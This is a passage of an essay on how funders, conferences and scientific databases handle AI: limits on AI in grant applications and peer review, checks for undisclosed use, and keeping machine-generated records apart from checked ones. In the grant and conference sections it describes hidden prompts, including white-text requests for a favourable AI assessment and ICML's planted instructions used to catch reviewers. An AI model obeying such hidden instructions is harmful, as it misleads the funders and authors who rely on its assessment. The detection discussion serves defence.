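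Funders should therefore set the checking budget per result instead of as a share of the grant. A group could then publish as many papers as it could afford to have checked, which is more sensible than limiting everyone to two a month. This would favour rich laboratories, so funders would have to pay to check doctoral students' first papers.

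## Rules on AI in grant applications and in peer review

Funders that pay for more checking will need the same specialists who already read their grant applications. A cell biologist who spends an hour on a weak proposal has an hour less for refereeing papers or repeating experiments. AI has made proposals and reviews much quicker to write, so funders now restrict its use by applicants and reviewers, and some conferences restrict its use by referees.

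Funders want rules on AI so that they can tell whether an applicant's idea is original and receive fewer applications. They also want grant reviewers to keep proposals confidential and make their own judgements. Researchers who submit papers mainly want honesty about the review, because an editor has told them that a fellow expert read their work.

### Whose idea it is

Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has refused to treat an application as original if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. NIH (2025) accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application but does not define "substantially". If staff detect AI use after awarding a grant, they can refer the researcher to the federal Office of Research Integrity and suspend or end the grant.

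NIH uses detection software to look for such applications, but the software is no better suited to enforcing this rule than journals' rules. It analyzes wording, so it may flag an application in which a researcher used a model to write up an original idea.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, relies on disclosure instead. In *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, it expects applicants to declare substantive uses, such as developing hypotheses or analysing data, but not translation or polishing. Applicants may not generate a section without human involvement. Declaring AI use does not affect the assessment, and assessors may not speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This protects honest applicants from stigma, but it also means that assessors do not look for undeclared use.

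The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) asks more directly for verification. Its guide for applicants, *2026 年度国家自然科学基金项目指南*, lets them use AI to follow research and collect references, provided that a person confirms the information and references are real and accurate. Applicants must declare and label what AI generated, and may not submit an application that AI wrote directly. Bela and Peng, in *China unveils new artificial intelligence guidelines*, reported a similar ban on "direct" use from the country's science ministry in December 2023.

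Other funders ask for less. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* (2023) only encourages applicants to disclose AI use. The European Research Council's position statement (ERC, 2023) lets applicants take help from AI or other people as long as they accept full responsibility for the proposal.

An interview is probably the best test of whether an applicant understands the plan. UKRI bans AI in its interviews and announced that it would use in-person checks of this kind for higher-risk awards from October 2026. It doesn't plan them for everyone because they take time.

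### How many applications people may submit

NIH found that AI tools had allowed some lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It now accepts at most six per person per calendar year, including renewals and resubmissions. Training and conference grants do not count toward the limit. According to Thesify, which sells writing software to academics, research education grants have also been exempt since March 2026.

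Applications to NIH have kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, counted before the small-business deadlines had passed. The previous record was 33,640, for May 2026, when the cap already applied. NIH does not say how much of the growth is due to AI. Some of the pressure on reviewers came from the lapse in government funding in autumn 2025, when many review meetings did not take place.

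Like arXiv's limit on papers, the cap was unlikely to hold the total down, because few researchers averaged more than six applications a year. Three reviewers write critiques of each application, so 35,000 applications need 105,000 critiques. If each takes five hours, which is a guess, that is 525,000 hours, or about 290 working years for one round. To cope, most panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. The middle third can still win money without any discussion, so no colleague can point out in the meeting that a reviewer has misread the plan.

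According to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF peer review process*, the National Science Foundation is also reducing its minimum for a full proposal from three outside reviews to two reviews, one of which may be internal.

China's NSFC and the ERC set stricter caps. Senior researchers may have at most two projects in most of NSFC's main schemes, counting new applications and grants they already hold. NSFC also tells universities not to set application quotas or push all their staff to apply. Under the ERC's 2027 programme, an applicant may normally submit only one proposal, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*. ERC president Maria Leptin describes the problem as growing demand on an unchanged budget.

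These limits save reviewers' time, but they restrict scientists regardless of how good their ideas are. UKRI is expanding an alternative called distributed peer review, in which applicants to a scheme review one another's proposals. If each applicant reviews eight, every proposal gets eight reviews whether 50 people apply or 500. However, applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and having to write eight reviews in a hurry gives them a reason to have a chatbot do it.

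### Grant reviewers

Kaiser (2023), in *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*, reports that the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard another scientist at a conference that April praise ChatGPT for drafting NIH reviews. The scientist described pasting in parts of a proposal and asking for an evaluation, and other listeners nodded. Siegle wrote a letter to NIH, which banned the practice in June.

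NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bars reviewers from using AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NIH's reason is confidentiality, because a useful critique requires detailed information from the application and nobody can guarantee where an AI company will store it. Reviewers sign an agreement to comply, and they can ask for an exception for accessibility tools. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, since October, the agency has had to write "Super Intelligence" for AI in its documents, which affects searches for newer rules.

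The National Science Foundation gives the same reason for a narrower ban. Its reviewers may not upload proposals to "non-approved" tools, so the agency could still approve one. Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI* reports that, for awards since December 2025, the agency's definition of misconduct covers fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed with AI tools, including in reviews.

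The European Research Council's guidelines, announced in March (ERC, 2026), rest on confidentiality and non-delegation. Non-delegation means that a reviewer may not hand over the task of understanding or evaluating a proposal. It applies even if the reviewer runs a model on their own computer, which would remove the confidentiality concern. Under *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, 2026), a reviewer may not ask even a local model to summarise a proposal to save time, judge its novelty, or write a first draft of the review. A secure local model may turn the reviewer's own bullet points into paragraphs if it adds no new judgements, though the council would rather have the bullet points.

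The ERC also forbids reviewers from asking a model whether a finished review has missed anything important, because deciding what is important is part of the judgement. This seems too strict. A reviewer who has read the proposal and written a report has already made the judgement, and can check each suggestion against the proposal before accepting or rejecting it.

| Funder | Applicants' use of AI | Limit on applications | Reviewers' use of AI |
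|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Not if AI substantially develops any section | Six a year per lead researcher | Not for analysis or critiques |
| NSF | Disclosure encouraged | Varies by programme | No uploading to tools it has not approved |
| UKRI | Disclosure of substantive use expected | Varies by scheme | Polishing language only |
| ERC | Allowed, with full responsibility | Normally one a year | Polishing language and background searches |
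| NSFC | Allowed for references and following research, if declared and checked | Two for senior researchers in most main schemes, counting current grants | Not covered in the applicants' guide |

The European Commission issues advice at a level above many national rules, but the advice is not binding. In the third version of its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, published in May 2026, the Commission asks researchers not to use AI substantially in peer review. It accepts using a model to look up a concept, but not to explain the main elements of a paper. STM, an association of scientific publishers, reports in *EU COM group on generative AI use in science* that new working groups are already considering changes to the parts on proposals, peer review and disclosure.

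Funders rarely explain how they will catch a reviewer who breaks these rules. The Australian Research Council, Australia's main funder of university research outside medicine, is more specific in its updated policy, which took effect on 28 April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*, assessors must answer questions about their AI use, and the council can remove an assessment on suspicion alone. Removal on suspicion is reasonable if the assessor loses only the review, and the council investigates before it imposes penalties.

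### Funders' own use of AI

Some funders forbid reviewers to use AI but may use it themselves. The Research Funders Policy Group, which includes UKRI, Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and the Royal Society, revised its *Funders joint statement* in June 2026. Members may process applications with secure AI tools but do not use them to make funding decisions.

"Process" covers both sorting applications by subject, which is clerical, and summarizing them, which can determine which weaknesses a busy panel notices. Innovation Research Caucus' *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review of the evidence for UKRI, found that AI can save effort in pre-screening and classifying applications, and advised against using it for peer review or final decisions. The Commission makes the same distinction.

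The US health agency ARPA-H has gone further and plans to try secure language models in the initial review for a programme called IGoR. Granted AI's *ARPA-H Will Let LLMs Read Your IGoR Proposal* quotes the agency's plan for the models to "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from short outlines of proposals. Granted AI sells software to grant applicants, so it has an interest in making this sound dramatic. Still, an ERC reviewer who used a language model this way would break the council's rules. ARPA-H does not appear to have published any results.

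Spain's "la Caixa" Foundation, a private funder, has used models trained on its past health proposals to flag those least likely to succeed, and people check the flagged proposals before rejecting them. This check catches good proposals that the models wrongly flag, as long as people read them properly. After rejecting a few hundred in a row, a person may stop reading carefully.

UKRI is starting more cautiously, with a trial on past applications, so no applicant can lose a grant because of it. With the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works, it will compare the AI's conclusions with the decisions that panels made. But this measures whether AI agrees with panels, so an AI that matched past decisions perfectly would also copy the panels' mistakes. Panels also don't agree much with one another. In a study published in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers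 assess 25 NIH applications and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application.

UKRI could learn more by checking which funded projects produced findings that later replicated, and whether the AI had rated those projects higher. The check would still leave out rejected projects, because nobody knows what they would have found.

Funders that let a model read applications also have to worry about hidden prompts, which are instructions to the AI that a human reader can't see, such as a request for a favourable assessment in white text on a white page. The Commission added a warning about them for funders in May. Comparing a proposal's extracted plain text with the visible page would catch the simple versions.

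### Reviewers of papers

Confidentiality matters less for many papers than for grant proposals. Machine-learning researchers often post a paper on arXiv before submitting it to a conference, so a reviewer who uploads it to a chatbot reveals nothing new. The authors can still object that a machine reviewed their paper when they were promised review by a peer.

AI may have written many of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, analysed 76,139 reviews and judged about 21% of them, or about 16,000, to be fully AI-written. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so using a model did not in itself break the rules.

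Papers at ICLR received about four reviews each. If the AI-written reviews fell at random, the chance that a paper received at least one was

$$1 - 0.79^4 \approx 61\%$$

About a fifth of papers would have received two or more AI reviews. Of roughly 19,500 papers, about 38 would have received four AI reviews and no human reviews. The real number could be higher, since reviewers in some subjects may use AI more.

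The 21% estimate could be too high or too low. Pangram tested its software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the software judged none of them fully AI-written. If that test covered 10,000 reviews, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would mean fewer than about 18 among the 60,000 human reviews of 2026. These errors would barely change the total, but each wrongly flagged reviewer could be unfairly accused. The software might also flag a reviewer who wrote careful notes in Chinese and had a model translate them into English, and it would miss anyone who restated a model's opinions in their own words.

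ICML, another large machine-learning conference, tried to avoid these problems in 2026 with two rules. One barred reviewers from using AI at all, and the other let them use it to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the paper or write the review. Reviewers said which rule they preferred, and those under the strict rule had agreed to it.

The organisers then hid instructions in the PDF of every submission for AI models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of about 170,000, which gives more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. People also checked every match by hand.

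The conference found that 506 reviewers had used AI after promising not to, in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. Many of them had to review because they had submitted papers of their own, and the conference rejected 497 of those papers. The rejections punished co-authors who had done nothing wrong, but also gave authors a strong reason to monitor each other.

The trap caught only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and pasted in the answer. A reviewer who copied out the abstract and the main theorem would have escaped, so 1% is a minimum. The trap will probably also work less well each year, because AI companies train their models to ignore hidden instructions in documents. Funders want models to get better at this, which conflicts with conferences' use of traps.

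### When an AI-assisted review is still a human check

Suppose a referee called Ben receives Ana's paper, with its unexplained Lemma 4, and gives it to a model. The model reports that the lemma is correct, and Ben writes that the proofs appear sound. The editor counts this as a human check of Lemma 4, although no human has checked it.

Now suppose the model produces the objection that the middle step fails when a certain number is negative. Ben tries $-1$, sees the step fail and reports it. He now has his own reason to think the proof is wrong, so this is human verification even though he would not have spotted the problem alone.

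Idrissi uses models' objections but does not treat their agreement as confirmation, and this practice suits referees too. An objection gives Ben something specific to check, which approval does not. A sensible rule would therefore let reviewers use AI to look for faults but forbid them to rely on it for praise or reassurance.

Referees should record their own view before they see an AI model's verdict, because reading the verdict first may influence them, as it did radiologists in an experiment published in 2023. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the rating was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the very experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

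Editors can test whether a reviewer has really checked a paper:

- **Questions.** The short call that could test Ana's grasp of Lemma 4 works for reviewers too, if the editor asks about one objection or one approved step.
- **Planted errors.** A journal adds known mistakes to a paper, with the authors' consent, and counts how many the reviewer finds.
- **A sealed first opinion.** The review site asks for a short assessment and saves it before it shows any AI report.

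In the 1990s, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers. The 221 who replied found two each on average, and 16% found none, so unaided human review is not a high standard. A conference could plant errors in papers and compare how many reviewers find with and without AI. This would be more informative than arguing about whether AI-assisted reviews are authentic. Testing 1% of ICLR's reviews this way would involve about 760 reviews, a tolerable burden.

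A planted-error test works less well for grant applications, because reviewers mostly judge whether an idea is promising, and that judgment has no known right answer. The funder can still plant factual errors, such as a sample size too small for the effect the applicant hopes to detect.

### Bans, disclosure and separate reviews

Bans are easiest to justify for confidential proposals, where a single upload can do irreversible harm, but they are hard to enforce on private computers. ICML's strict rule covered only people who had agreed to it, and hundreds of them still broke it in the crudest way. No funder seems to have published a comparable count of violations, so nobody knows how well the NIH ban works. A total ban also discourages the kind of fault-finding Ben did in the second example.

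Allowing AI use if reviewers disclose it keeps that benefit but depends on their honesty. Researchers rarely disclose AI use in their papers, and reviewers have even less reason to, because they are usually anonymous. The ICLR figures suggest that when a conference allows AI assistance, some reviewers let the AI do everything. Disclosure would be more informative if reviewers had to state on the review form which objections came from a model and whether they had confirmed each one.

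There is also some evidence that undisclosed AI reviews change decisions. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that AI helped write at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. Those reviews tended to give higher scores, and papers near the acceptance threshold were about 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they received one. When places are limited, a paper's acceptance should not depend on whether a referee used a chatbot.

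Separate reviews avoid that problem because everyone knows which report the AI wrote. The AAAI-26 conference gave 22,977 papers an additional review, labelled as AI-generated and without a score. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. This is encouraging, but opinions of a review do not show whether it caught the errors, and authors may like a polite, detailed report that misses the main flaw.

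A model can also comment on the human review instead of the paper. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, an AI system sent some reviewers private suggestions when their comments were vague, rude or seemed to misunderstand the paper. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews. The reviewers had already read the papers and still decided what their reviews said, so the system supported human verification without replacing any of it.

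On this evidence, the best arrangement for papers is to have the referee write a review first, then require them to answer a labelled AI review point by point. Editors should not count the AI review towards the minimum number of reviews. Otherwise a journal that requires three referees will soon have two human referees and an AI, and later perhaps only one human, while its published standard stays at three.

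The same arrangement could work for grants if the model runs on the funder's own secure computers and shows its objections only after reviewers have submitted their scores. It would take reviewers more time than a ban on AI or unrestricted use, because they would have to read the proposal and then the objections. Funders short of reviewers will find the extra time hard to accept, so they should try the arrangement first on larger awards.

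## Keeping machine-generated records apart from checked ones

Scientists who look up a record in a database often can't tell whether a person ever checked it, whereas an editor who keeps a labelled AI review separate from the human ones can always see which is which.

Suppose a biologist sequences a new bacterium and finds 4,000 genes. Most of them carry instructions for proteins, and nobody has time to test thousands of proteins, so software searches public databases for similar ones and copies the description of the closest match. The new entries go into the databases too, and software will later copy from them.

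Mistakes spread the same way. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and in the 1990s somebody mistook one that releases urea for a related one that releases ammonia. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mistake reached almost every database and many research projects. The exception was MetaCyc, where curators, the specialists who maintain the entries, work from published experiments.

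Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) report in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that this mistake lasted more than 20 years, and they suspect that copying from copies is common. In 2017, only about 7,000 of the 214,000 proteins with a specific enzyme number in UniProt, the main protein database, had experimental evidence for that number.

### What mixing costs

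Suppose a database has 100,000 entries that people have checked, of which 1% are wrong, and 900,000 that a program wrote, of which 15% are wrong. The checked group has 1,000 wrong entries and the program's group has 135,000. If nobody marks which entries are which, a user faces an overall error rate of 13.6%.

Now a program copies descriptions from this database to new proteins, and 5% of the time it copies from a protein that is not similar enough. A new entry is right only if both the source and the copying are right, so the error rates are

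$$1 - 0.864 \times 0.95 \approx 18\% \text{ (copying from the mix)}$$

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 6\% \text{ (copying from examined entries only)}$$

The gap widens if programs keep copying from the latest entries. After five rounds that start from the mix of checked and machine-generated entries, about 33% of the newest entries are wrong. If every round copies from the checked entries instead, the rate stays at 6%.

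Copying only from examined entries leaves fewer to choose from, so the closest match may be a more distant relative. In this example, using only examined entries is still the better choice until the copying error rises from 5% to about 17%. The error might well rise that far for an unusual protein, so deleting the automatic entries would be a mistake. Users need to be able to tell the two groups apart and choose between them.

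Training an AI model on a mix of machine-generated and checked records is another form of copying. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models get worse when each generation trains on text produced by the last, an effect called model collapse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that earlier analyses assumed a single chain of models. In reality, thousands of models draw on shared text and add to it, so contamination can spread among them like an infection. A letter in *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, predicts the same for research as AI-written papers accumulate in the literature.

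Machine-generated records can help train a model when they can be told apart from checked ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned first from experimental structures. Its developers then had it predict about 350,000 more and retrained it on a mix in which three-quarters of the examples were predictions, and it improved. They kept the experimental structures in the mix and left out the parts of the predictions the model was unsure of, which they could do only because they knew which examples were predictions.

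Pop and colleagues also concede that database errors seem to have done limited harm so far, partly because careful scientists run follow-up experiments. Those experiments cost money, and scientists have made few systematic attempts to measure the errors.

Mixing machine-generated records with checked ones also makes AI models hard to test. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, examined a model's predictions for 453 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. In 121 cases the prediction matched the enzyme number in UniProt, but 87% of those numbers had already been in the version of UniProt used to train the model.

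### UniProt's two sections

UniProt keeps its entries in two sections. For each Swiss-Prot entry, a curator has read the literature on the protein, weighed any computer predictions and written up the result. In TrEMBL, programs fill in the entries. These programs include ProtNLM, a language model that proposes names for protein functions, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights*. When a curator reviews a TrEMBL entry, it moves to Swiss-Prot.

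In January, UniProt (2026) had 574,627 reviewed entries and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, or about 350 unreviewed for each reviewed. By 4 November, the reviewed section had grown by 1,446 entries to 576,073, according to release statistics from UniProt (2026). At that pace, curators would need more than 100,000 years to review the rest, although they also spend time updating old entries.

UniProt (2025) therefore announced that from the first release of 2026 it would restrict unreviewed entries mainly to reference proteomes, each the full set of proteins from a genome chosen to represent its species. It would still keep other entries that have experimental evidence about function or other important data, such as a 3D structure. This doesn't directly save curators time, but it leaves fewer near-identical copies of a mistake for software to find.

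Swiss-Prot entries are reviewed, but only 21.2% have direct evidence that the protein exists. For 66.9%, curators infer its existence from similar proteins. A biologist who treats every entry as experimental fact would often be wrong about where the information came from.

Evidence codes deal with this by labelling each statement instead of each entry. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do, attaches a code to every use of a term. Four of them show the range:

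| Code | Short for | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from Direct Assay | An experiment tested this function directly |
| IMP | Inferred from Mutant Phenotype | Changing the gene had an effect that points to this function |
| ISS | Inferred from Sequence or Structural Similarity | A curator judged the protein similar enough to a known one |
| IEA | Inferred from Electronic Annotation | A program assigned the function and no curator reviewed it |

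One protein can have an IDA code (inferred from direct assay) for binding iron and an IEA code (inferred from electronic annotation) for its location in the cell. Someone building a training set can keep the first annotation and drop the second with a one-line filter. BioCyc, the family of databases that includes MetaCyc, uses finer codes, such as "reaction blocked in mutant", and supports each with a citation.

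### How many automatic entries are wrong

The standard measurement of labeling errors comes from Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*. They took 37 enzyme families that laboratories had studied thoroughly and collected 7,255 database entries labeled as members of those families. They counted a label as correct only if the entry matched the patterns of both its family and the wider group, contained the parts known to carry out the chemical reaction, and scored above a cutoff for similarity to the family.

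Swiss-Prot had almost no errors in most enzyme families. In three databases that relied mainly on programs, including TrEMBL, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across the six wider groups of families. About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR, one of the three, were descriptions more specific than the evidence allowed, such as naming an exact enzyme when the evidence supported only a general type.

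The share of wrong descriptions also rose, from almost none of the relevant sequences deposited in GenBank NR in 1993 to about 40% of those deposited in 2005. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a sample of 111 wrong entries, 96% still had the same description. GenBank is an archive, so its staff preserve what submitters wrote and mostly can't correct it themselves.

These numbers are over 15 years old, and the 37 families came from groups of lookalike enzymes that do different jobs, which are harder to label correctly than most. Newer work suggests that the problem persists. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, examined a single class of enzyme with 1,058 sequences in the database BRENDA. They had bacteria make 122 of the proteins and got 65 in a form they could test. Of the 24 that contained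 the expected building block, 14 worked as labelled. The other 41 lacked it, and the tests indicated that they belonged in other classes. Proteins without the building block made up 78% of the class.

That is only one class, which Rembeza and Engqvist chose partly because it is easy to test. Their computer survey of the whole of BRENDA is a better guide to the general level, and it found that nearly 18% of sequences did not resemble any tested member of the class they were assigned to. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes a newer program that did not assign the expected label to 86% of the 2017 sequences in Rembeza and Engqvist's class, but a program's disagreement is weaker evidence than an experiment.

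Caspi and colleagues measured the benefit of curation by counting what curators changed. Across ten bacterial genomes, curators changed the description of a protein's function for about 13% of proteins on average, with a range of 5.3% to 22.7% per genome. Some changes only filled in a blank, so the rate of outright errors was lower. On the other hand, curators could mostly correct only proteins with published research.

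### Predicted shapes beside measured ones

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) has collected the 3D structures of proteins since 1971. For years it also accepted purely theoretical models. A 2005 workshop recommended limiting the archive to structures based substantially on measurements of a real sample, and the PDB stopped accepting theoretical models in October 2006. Modellers can instead deposit them in the ModelArchive, which a Swiss group built for the purpose.

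This looked like housekeeping at the time, when predictions were mostly poor. Twelve years later, it let AlphaFold's developers download a large set of structures and know that nearly all of them came from experiments.

AlphaFold's more than 200 million predictions are in a database separate from the PDB. But since 2022, the PDB's American website has shown about a million predicted structures next to the experimental ones. Pop and colleagues put the ratio at five predictions to one experiment. The site gives predictions a different icon and leaves them out of searches unless the user asks for them. Each prediction also has a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid in the protein.

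### Crystals that nobody has made

Materials science databases also distinguish calculated structures from measured ones. The Crystallography Open Database takes measured crystal structures and has a sister database for theoretical ones. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database puts calculated structures in a separate category. The Materials Project, which publishes calculated properties, marks a compound as theoretical if it has no match among the experimental structures.

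GNoME predicted 380,000 crystals, few of which anybody has made, greatly increasing the number of records that need to be labelled as predictions. If a prediction isn't labelled, software that matches a powder's X-ray pattern to it may report that the laboratory has made the predicted compound. That report looks like experimental confirmation, and another database may record it as such.

A label reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The A-Lab's software handled its targets as predictions and still misidentified some of its powders. A good rule would be to count a prediction as an experimental record only after a person has compared it with the known disordered mixtures of the same elements.

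### Sequences designed by a model

Rules are weakest for DNA sequences. GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive, and the DNA Data Bank of Japan (DDBJ) have shared all their public sequences with one another since 1987. In March they agreed on common minimum requirements for accepting data, which DDBJ set out in *INSDC minimal specifications for submitting nucleotide sequence data* (2026). None of the three appears to require submitters to say whether an AI model designed a sequence.

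Older database rules separate out some machine-generated sequences. In 2012, GenBank refused sequences "without a physical counterpart", which would have excluded a design that existed only on a computer. Once somebody has built the DNA, they can submit its sequence as a synthetic construct, a submission type that NCBI's *Submission Portal* still lists. But that category also covers ordinary laboratory tools, such as the loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. UniProt leaves synthetic sequences out of TrEMBL.

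In September 2025, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that an AI model had written the entire genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, and anyone can sequence their DNA, so their genomes are checked records in the ordinary sense. But they are not evidence about evolution, and a biologist who unknowingly included them in a family tree of natural viruses would infer ancestors that never existed.

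The archives could fix most of this with one required field that records the design method, the model's name, and whether anyone has made and tested the result. They would still depend on submitters to be honest. Pop and colleagues know of no tool that can identify computer-generated data, so a designed sequence submitted as natural would probably go unnoticed.

### Libraries of proofs

Lean libraries may need this separation too, even though the kernel checks every proof, because a badly chosen definition can pass the kernel. Anyone who builds on that definition inherits the fault, roughly as errors spread through protein databases when descriptions are copied from one entry to another.

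Mathlib's volunteer reviewers judge definitions as well as proofs. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reports that their backlog of contributions is growing, partly because of AI tools, and that Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed diverting AI-written contributions to a separate library called "merely true".

Two libraries now do something close to this. In Tau Ceti, people write and review the roadmaps that say what the library should contain, and AI agents write the code. AI reviewers check the code against rules that people wrote, including rules against empty statements and wrong definitions. Lean Pool's *lean-pool* is a looser archive that takes finished projects by people or machines after automatic tests and an AI review. It holds 406 projects and 14.9 million lines, about six times as many lines as Mathlib.

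Tau Ceti's organisers consider AI-written definitions untrustworthy at first. They expect faults to show up as people and agents use the definitions to prove more theorems. But a definition that is slightly too narrow could pass this test, and AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI systems that wrote it.

Tau Ceti's most sensible rule is that its organisers will not submit its material to Mathlib, but any Mathlib contributor may take something from it, improve it and submit it under their own name. Mathlib's reviewers therefore see only what some person thought worth improving and submitting, rather than a queue of a million machine-written lines.

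In Lean, unlike in a protein database, software can trace every definition that a theorem uses, so it could list the ones from Tau Ceti or Lean Pool without relying on anyone's label. This would not identify AI-written code inside Mathlib.

Palomar, a registry of verified mathematics, has a submission template that separates the statement from the proof, putting it in its own small file that a person can audit. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence asks companies to do much the same. Terence Tao announced the registry in *Palomar* on the blog What's new, partly to help readers who don't know Lean.

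### Places for unread papers

Manuscripts that no one has read or formalised also need somewhere to go. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts in its own repository. The preprint site viXra, which accepts nearly everything, opened a sister site for AI-assisted papers in 2025. In September 2026 the mathematician Marco Trombetti proposed a more active version in *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), an essay about the site of the same name, which he had built with friends and colleagues.

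ProofForum openly accepts AI-generated proofs as unverified. Other mathematicians can point out gaps, repair them, note that a result is already known, or certify that the proof seems right. Trombetti wants separate credit for generating a proof, checking it and turning it into something people can learn from. He also thinks a public record of what AI systems have tried, including the failures, would stop several groups from paying for the same search.

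He has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory, without checking every detail. On arXiv, such carelessness could lead to a ban if it left visible traces. On ProofForum it does little harm, because readers there should not assume that anyone has checked the paper.

The weakness of a separate forum is that no one has to read what is posted there. A paper on an obscure problem might wait years for a reader, and a forum of 10,000 unread proofs adds nothing to verification capacity. The forum still has some value because it keeps those proofs from being mistaken for checked results, provided that people who collect papers to train models also keep the two apart.

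### Records that fit neither group

Much scientific work is now done partly by people and partly by machines. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Claude for help finding theorem names and remembering syntax, then pasted in the relevant bits. In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2026) about naming AI systems as co-authors of code, he wondered whether the result was still his.

A version of this problem with higher stakes arises in crystallography, where researchers often start from an AlphaFold prediction and adjust it until it fits their X-ray measurements. The final structure reflects the experiment where the measurements are sharp, but may retain the prediction where they are blurred. A single label for the whole structure would be wrong for some parts, so each part should have its own label, as with evidence codes. Proof libraries can have looser rules for help like Kontorovich's, and recording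 who has read the definitions is enough.

Labels also get lost when people move data. In UniProt's plain-text downloads, the line above each sequence starts with "sp" for Swiss-Prot or "tr" for TrEMBL, and a script that keeps only the sequence discards that label. Schnoes and colleagues describe a similar loss with a name from Pfam, a catalogue of protein families. Pfam used "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for domains, which are building blocks that many enzymes share. Other databases copied the name without the word "domain" or the source, so it seemed to describe an enzyme that does both jobs, though no enzyme in that group does.

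AlphaFold's files store the confidence score in the column that experimental files use for how much each atom's position varies. A high number means high confidence in an AlphaFold file but high variation in an experimental one, so a program that processes an AlphaFold file as experimental will treat the least certain parts as the most certain.

Pop and colleagues aren't sure that people who build training sets use origin labels even when they are available. The easiest remedy is to include only checked entries in a database's default download. Archives could also put the origin in each record's permanent identifier, which scripts rarely discard.

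Keeping predictions separate from experimental results is hardest to justify when the prediction is more accurate. In 2006 the crystallographer Geoffrey Chang retracted five papers because a program written in his laboratory had swapped two columns of data, which made his protein structures wrong. In 2009 a University of Alabama at Birmingham investigation concluded that a researcher there had probably fabricated structures in the Protein Data Bank. All of these structures had counted as experimental, but confident AlphaFold predictions would very likely have been more accurate.

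The label "experimental" records only where an entry came from, so databases need a separate field for how reliable it is. They should not move confident predictions into the checked group, because the confidence score comes from the model that made the prediction. In 2023, Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong.

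When a confident prediction conflicts with an old experimental structure, curators should have someone go back to the measurements, which the PDB has required crystallographers to deposit since 2008. Chang's mistake came to light only because another group happened to publish the structure of a similar protein, and the two didn't match.

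## Keeping a reserve of practised experts

Curators can check a doubtful protein structure against its X-ray measurements only while somebody can still interpret those measurements. If software does that work for twenty years, there may be nobody left who can. An expert reserve would prevent this by keeping some specialists in practice. Airlines have the longest experience of the problem, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots must still be able to take over.

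### What pilots must do and what regulators advise

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at night, with unreliable speed readings. One pilot kept pulling the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died. Four years later, the pilots of Asiana flight 214 let their speed fall too low while approaching San Francisco in clear weather, believing that the automatic throttle was maintaining it. The Boeing 777 hit the sea wall, and three people died.

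These crashes are the usual argument for making pilots practise, but a different crash led to the main US training rule. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled near Buffalo and killed 50 people. Congress passed a law on pilot training the next year, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its rule in 2013. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, airlines did not have to comply until 12 March 2019, ten years and a month after the crash.

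That US federal rule (eCFR, *§ 121.423 Pilots*) requires airline pilots to train in an advanced simulator every 24 months. They practise flying by hand at low speed, without reliable speed readings (the problem Air France's crew faced), and during an instrument departure and arrival. They also practise recovering by hand from stalls and other dangerous positions. Every 36 months they practise recovering from a bounced landing.

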